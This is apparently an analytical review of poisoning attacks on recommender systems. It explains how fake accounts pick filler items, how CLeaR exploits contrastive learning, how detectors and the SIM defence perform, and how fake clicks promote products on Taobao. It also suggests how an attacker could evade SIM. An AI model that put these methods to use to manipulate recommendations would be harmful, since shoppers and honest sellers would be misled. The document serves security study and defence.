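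Embeddings respond similarly, because products that share contexts get similar vectors. Sun and colleagues used the same principle in their integrity attacks on link prediction.

### Poisoning a random-walk recommender

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender based on random walks, a type they say eBay and Huawei's app store have deployed. Each edge carries a rating from 1 to 5, and the walk is more likely to follow edges with higher ratings. At every step, the walk jumps back to its starting user with probability 0.3. The system recommends the ten items, among those the user hasn't rated, where the walk spends the most time in the long run.

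The attacker knows the algorithm and all the ratings, and adds fake accounts numbering 0.5% to 5% of the genuine users. Each fake account gives the target item the top rating and rates ten other items, called fillers. The fillers determine which genuine users' walks reach the fake account, so the attack consists mainly of choosing good fillers.

Ideally, the attacker would maximise the number of users who see the target, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Fang and colleagues replace it with a smooth penalty. If an item on a user's list has share p and the target has share t, the penalty for that item is

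1/(1 + e^(−(p − t)/b)).

With b = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 0.88 when the item leads the target by 0.02 and 0.12 when it trails by 0.02. The sum of the penalties over all lists is roughly the number of items that still outrank the target. The attack lets a fake account's ratings take any value from 0 to 5, adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce this sum, and keeps the ten items with the highest values as fillers. It then draws each filler's actual rating from a bell curve fitted to the genuine ratings of that item, which makes the account resemble a larger number of real users. The attack then repeats this procedure for the next account.

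The tests used 100,000 film ratings by 943 MovieLens users and 48,843 ratings of Amazon videos by 5,073 users. The table shows the hit ratio, the percentage of genuine users whose ten recommendations include the target item. Each figure is an average over ten target items, each of which had at most five ratings.

| Graph and share of fake accounts | No attack | Random fillers | Chosen fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
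| Films, 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Films, 5% | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Videos, 1% | 0.01 | 3.17 | 5.76 |
| Videos, 5% | 0.01 | 25.00 | 28.45 |

Fang and colleagues describe the rise from 0.01% to 5.76% as a 580-fold increase, but the starting figure amounts to half a user, so the multiple is not very informative. About 51 fake accounts put the target on the lists of about 290 people, compared with about 160 for the same number of accounts with random fillers. On the film graph, 47 fake accounts added the target to the lists of only 12 people.

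The number of ratings per item probably explains much of this difference. The average film has 59 ratings, but the average video has only 4.5, so 51 top ratings make a video stand out whatever else the accounts rate. Fang and colleagues also suspect that sparse data are easier to attack.

They also tested the fake accounts on a recommender that factorises the table of ratings instead of using random walks on the graph. For randomly chosen videos, accounts equal to 1% of users raised the hit ratio from 0.01% to 41.58%, but accounts with random fillers raised it to 41.42%. On the film graph, random fillers did slightly better than chosen ones with the same share of fake accounts. The attack therefore transfers to this recommender, but its success there comes from the many top ratings, and the calculation on the graph adds almost nothing.

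### Catching the fake accounts

Fang and colleagues trained a detector on 150 genuine users and 150 fake ones made by the same attack. It uses features such as how far a user's ratings are from each item's average. When fake accounts made up 1% of users, the detector missed 39% of them on the film graph and 22% on the video graph. When they made up 5%, it missed 42% and 50%, respectively.

Removing the flagged accounts reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. For randomly chosen videos, the hit ratio fell from 6.25% to 1.97% at the smaller budget and from 29.66% to 17.88% at the larger one. The detector also flagged about 7% of genuine video users. At the smaller budget, which used 40 fake accounts, that was roughly 370 people, so nine in ten flagged accounts were genuine. A shop could still show these users popular products, but they would lose personal recommendations.

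These results may overstate how well the defence works, because the defender had examples of the exact attack to learn from. Feng, Yang and colleagues describe newer attacks in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* that imitate genuine users more closely, limit the number of fake actions and need less knowledge of the system. Checks on internet addresses would provide other evidence, but Fang and colleagues cite a study of the market for fake social-network accounts in which half of the compromised machines ran fewer than ten accounts each.

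### Why contrastive learning can help a promoter

Newer recommenders often add contrastive learning to a graph neural network, which tends to make them more accurate and less sensitive to noise. But Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, found that it also makes them more vulnerable to attacks that promote chosen items.

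The tests compared LightGCN, a graph neural network for recommendation, with four contrastive methods built on it. LightGCN's training pulls each user's vector towards items the user chose and away from items the user did not choose. Popular items are chosen more often, so they cluster with users, while unpopular items end up far from nearly all users. The contrastive loss pushes all vectors apart, which breaks up that cluster. This gives obscure products a better chance of being recommended, whether they are good products or a fraudster's.

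The attacker controls fake accounts equal to 1% of the genuine users, and each makes no more choices than an average user. In the simple attack, the accounts choose the target items and a random selection of others. Wang and colleagues designed a stronger attack, CLeaR, which repeatedly retrains the recommender and picks interactions to raise the targets' ranks and spread the vectors still more evenly. The table gives the percentage hit ratio among each user's first 50 recommendations on DouBan, a graph of film ratings, and Epinions, a graph of product reviews.

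| Recommender | DouBan, simple | DouBan, CLeaR | Epinions, simple | Epinions, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| SSL4Rec | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 5.56 |
| SGL | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 4.15 |
| SimGCL | 0.58 | 1.59 | 1.17 | 3.42 |
| XSimGCL | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 4.70 |

Every contrastive method was easier to manipulate than plain LightGCN. The rates are still low in absolute terms, and they include targets that appear anywhere in a list of 50, which few customers read to the end.

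CLeaR normally uses the recommender's internal parameters. When the attacker had only the interaction data and trained a separate LightGCN as a surrogate, the attack on DouBan kept between 82% and 94% of its hit ratio. This suggests the attack can work without access to those parameters, although all the victim models were also built on LightGCN.

The evidence that spreading the vectors causes the weakness is more mixed. Wang and colleagues ran CLeaR with the spreading aim alone and reported a clearly higher hit ratio than with no attack. But fake accounts that choose the targets raise the hit ratio even without that aim, so the simple attack is a fairer comparison. Spreading alone beat the simple attack in five of the eight combinations of graph and contrastive method and did worse in the other three.

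### Singular values and a defence

The same research group returned to the question in July 2025 with *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They trace the weakness to the singular values of the table of vectors, which measure how much the vectors vary in each direction.

If every vector has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to N, the number of users and items. Take four vectors in two dimensions. If three point the same way and the fourth is at right angles to them, the squares are 3 and 1. If two point each way, the squares are 2 and 2. For two nearly identical views of the graph, the 2025 study proves that the contrastive loss is always below

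N × (largest square) − N + N log N.

This bound is 13.5 for the uneven arrangement and 9.5 for the even one. The study concludes that training to reduce the loss evens out the singular values, so no single direction, such as popularity, dominates.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. For Epinions, which has 87,552 users and items, and vectors with 128 dimensions, the bound is at least about 61 million, but the loss cannot exceed 1.2 million with the settings used in the proof. The bound therefore has no effect, however far training lowers the loss. Measurements support the explanation better. On DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla, a graph of visits to places, LightGCN's singular values dropped sharply after the first few, while those of the contrastive version declined more gradually.

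The proposed defence, SIM, uses the same singular values to look for promoted items. It rebuilds every item's vector from the few strongest directions and measures the error. Genuine items share patterns, so their errors should be small. A promoted item is linked to an unnatural mixture of users, so it fits the patterns poorly. SIM flags items whose error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. It then adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each flagged item away from the users closest to it, rather than deleting the item.

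The table shows results for XSimGCL under CLeaR. Each cell gives recall, the percentage of a user's hidden genuine choices that appear among the first 50 recommendations, followed by the hit ratio of the promoted items.

| Graph (recall / hit ratio) | No defence | SIM | Deleting all flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 14.68 / 0.36 | 14.89 / 0 | 12.89 / 0 |
| Epinions | 23.92 / 1.64 | 24.10 / 1.44 | 22.58 / 0 |
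| Gowalla | 18.84 / 0.15 | 19.37 / 0.03 | 17.46 / 0 |

SIM stopped the attack on DouBan but barely affected it on Epinions. Deleting the flagged items reduced the hit ratio to zero on all three graphs, so SIM had found all ten promoted items even on Epinions, but its penalty failed there. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since pushing an item away from its few users can also destroy genuine connections. Recall fell after the deletion, which suggests that SIM also flagged many legitimate items. One threshold they tested was one standard deviation, which about 16% of items would exceed if the errors were normally distributed.

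SIM reportedly cuts the hit ratio at least tenfold on DouBan and Gowalla, but in the table the cut on Gowalla is fivefold, and for SGL under the simple attack it is only 10%. The size of the threat is also uncertain, since CLeaR's hit ratio against SSL4Rec on DouBan was 1.81% in the 2023 tests but 0.18% in the 2025 tests.

An operator who doesn't know which items are fraudulent would also have trouble choosing the threshold, because the defence weakened above three standard deviations on DouBan but above one on the other two graphs. The attackers in these tests also did not plan for SIM. CLeaR already optimises two aims, and an attacker could add a third that keeps the promoted items' rebuilding errors small.

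### Product embeddings at Taobao

Taobao, Alibaba's largest shopping site, has used random-walk embeddings on a far larger scale than any of these tests. *Billion-scale Commodity Embedding for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for one billion users and two billion products. Its graph contains only products. When a customer clicks two products in succession within a session, usually an hour long, the system adds weight to a directed edge from the first to the second. It runs DeepWalk on this graph and selects as candidates the products whose vectors are most similar to those of products the customer has already viewed. A separate neural network then ranks the candidates. In a live comparison, customers clicked more often on these recommendations than on those from Taobao's earlier methods.

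A fake account that clicks a popular phone and then a charger adds weight to the edge between them. In principle, a new product's embedding is especially easy to move. If the charger is new and all its clicks come from accounts that alternate between it and the phone, every walk from the charger goes straight to the phone, however few accounts took part.

As partial protection, the system ignores visits shorter than one second and drops accounts that make more than 3,500 clicks or buy 1,000 items in less than three months. A patient fraudster can stay under the limit, however, and one account could still move between two products almost 3,500 times. The system can also mix a product's category, shop and price into its vector, which reduces the influence of clicks. The ranking network may also place a poor product low even if the embedding makes it a candidate, so a hit ratio measured on vectors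 alone overstates what customers would see.

The homepage has since become more complicated. *AliBoost* (2025) describes separate systems that propose new items, mainstream items, short videos, live broadcasts and advertisements. If a fraudster corrupts one of these systems, the items it proposes still have to compete with those from the others. But the platform also deliberately boosts items with little history, and fraudsters often promote such items.

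### Fake clicks in operation

Fraudsters do use this method. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks tie a low-quality product to popular ones so that the shop recommends it to the popular products' customers. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it a common form of fraud on Taobao and illustrates it with three accounts that each click the same three popular products and one target.

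One study used a Taobao graph of 996,090 customers, 381,611 products and 3.1 million edges. About 19,000 edges (0.62%) are labelled fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate, and the rest have no label. Nobody checked most of the graph, so the 0.62% does not estimate how common fraud is. Some labels came from Taobao's experts. Others came from a search for dense groups, where the team labelled clicks as attacks even if the experts were not fully convinced. The team also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under its direction. The data therefore mix real and staged campaigns, and the published figures do not separate them.

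Yu and colleagues' detector combines the graph's structure, customer and product attributes, and the labels. It found 98% of the labelled fraudulent clicks in the test set, and 93% of the clicks it flagged were fraudulent. Li and colleagues' method found all the fraudulent clicks, but more than half the clicks it flagged were legitimate. FRAUDAR, which resists camouflage on review graphs, flagged almost every click and did no better than chance.

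The test was easier than daily use would be. The team counted clicks as legitimate if they involved a customer or product with only one edge, and a simple filter on the number of edges classifies many of those correctly. Fraud also made up 15% of the labelled clicks. The detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the legitimate ones. If all the unlabelled clicks were legitimate and the same rate applied, it would wrongly flag about 41,000 of them, more than twice the number of clicks labelled fraudulent.

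These accounts show that people try to promote products with fake clicks, and that Taobao considers the problem worth the cost of experts and hired attackers. They don't include figures for the extra recommendations or sales the clicks produced. If sellers keep paying for clicks, that would suggest some campaigns work, but it could also mean that the people selling the clicks advertise well.

Fang and colleagues cite a more limited attack that worked on three live services, YouTube, Amazon and Google's search engine. It planted false entries in individual users' browsing histories, which changed those users' recommendations without poisoning the data for everyone else. The attack was hard to carry out on a large scale because it relied on a web security flaw.

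### Promoting one product or spoiling them all

A seller who promotes a product keeps the extra sales, while someone who makes all of a platform's recommendations worse must pay for the fake accounts and share any benefit with every competitor of the platform. Sellers on the platform would lose from such an attack, because customers would learn to ignore the recommendations, which would then do little for any product. A rival platform might have a motive, but published cases of this kind of sabotage are much harder to find than cases of promotion.

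Pushing down a competitor's product is a more plausible goal. Fang and colleagues treat it as a form of promotion, since promoting other items can push the competitor's product off the list. This takes more effort than promoting one's own product, because a competitor's product ranked third on a list of ten disappears only after eight other items overtake it.

Promotion is also hard to notice in the metrics that operators usually watch. In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, the targets' hit ratio rose under the simple attack while the contrastive methods' overall recall stayed stable, so monitoring recall alone would not have revealed the attack. Checking individual items is more informative, particularly those that suddenly reach many users they had no earlier connection to, although newly popular products show much the same pattern.

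General damage could still arise unintentionally. If 1,000 sellers each reached 0.36% of users, the rate for CLeaR against XSimGCL on DouBan in 2025, the average list of 50 would contain between three and four promoted products. But the promotions might displace one another. The experiments don't show which would happen, because they promoted only ten products at a time.
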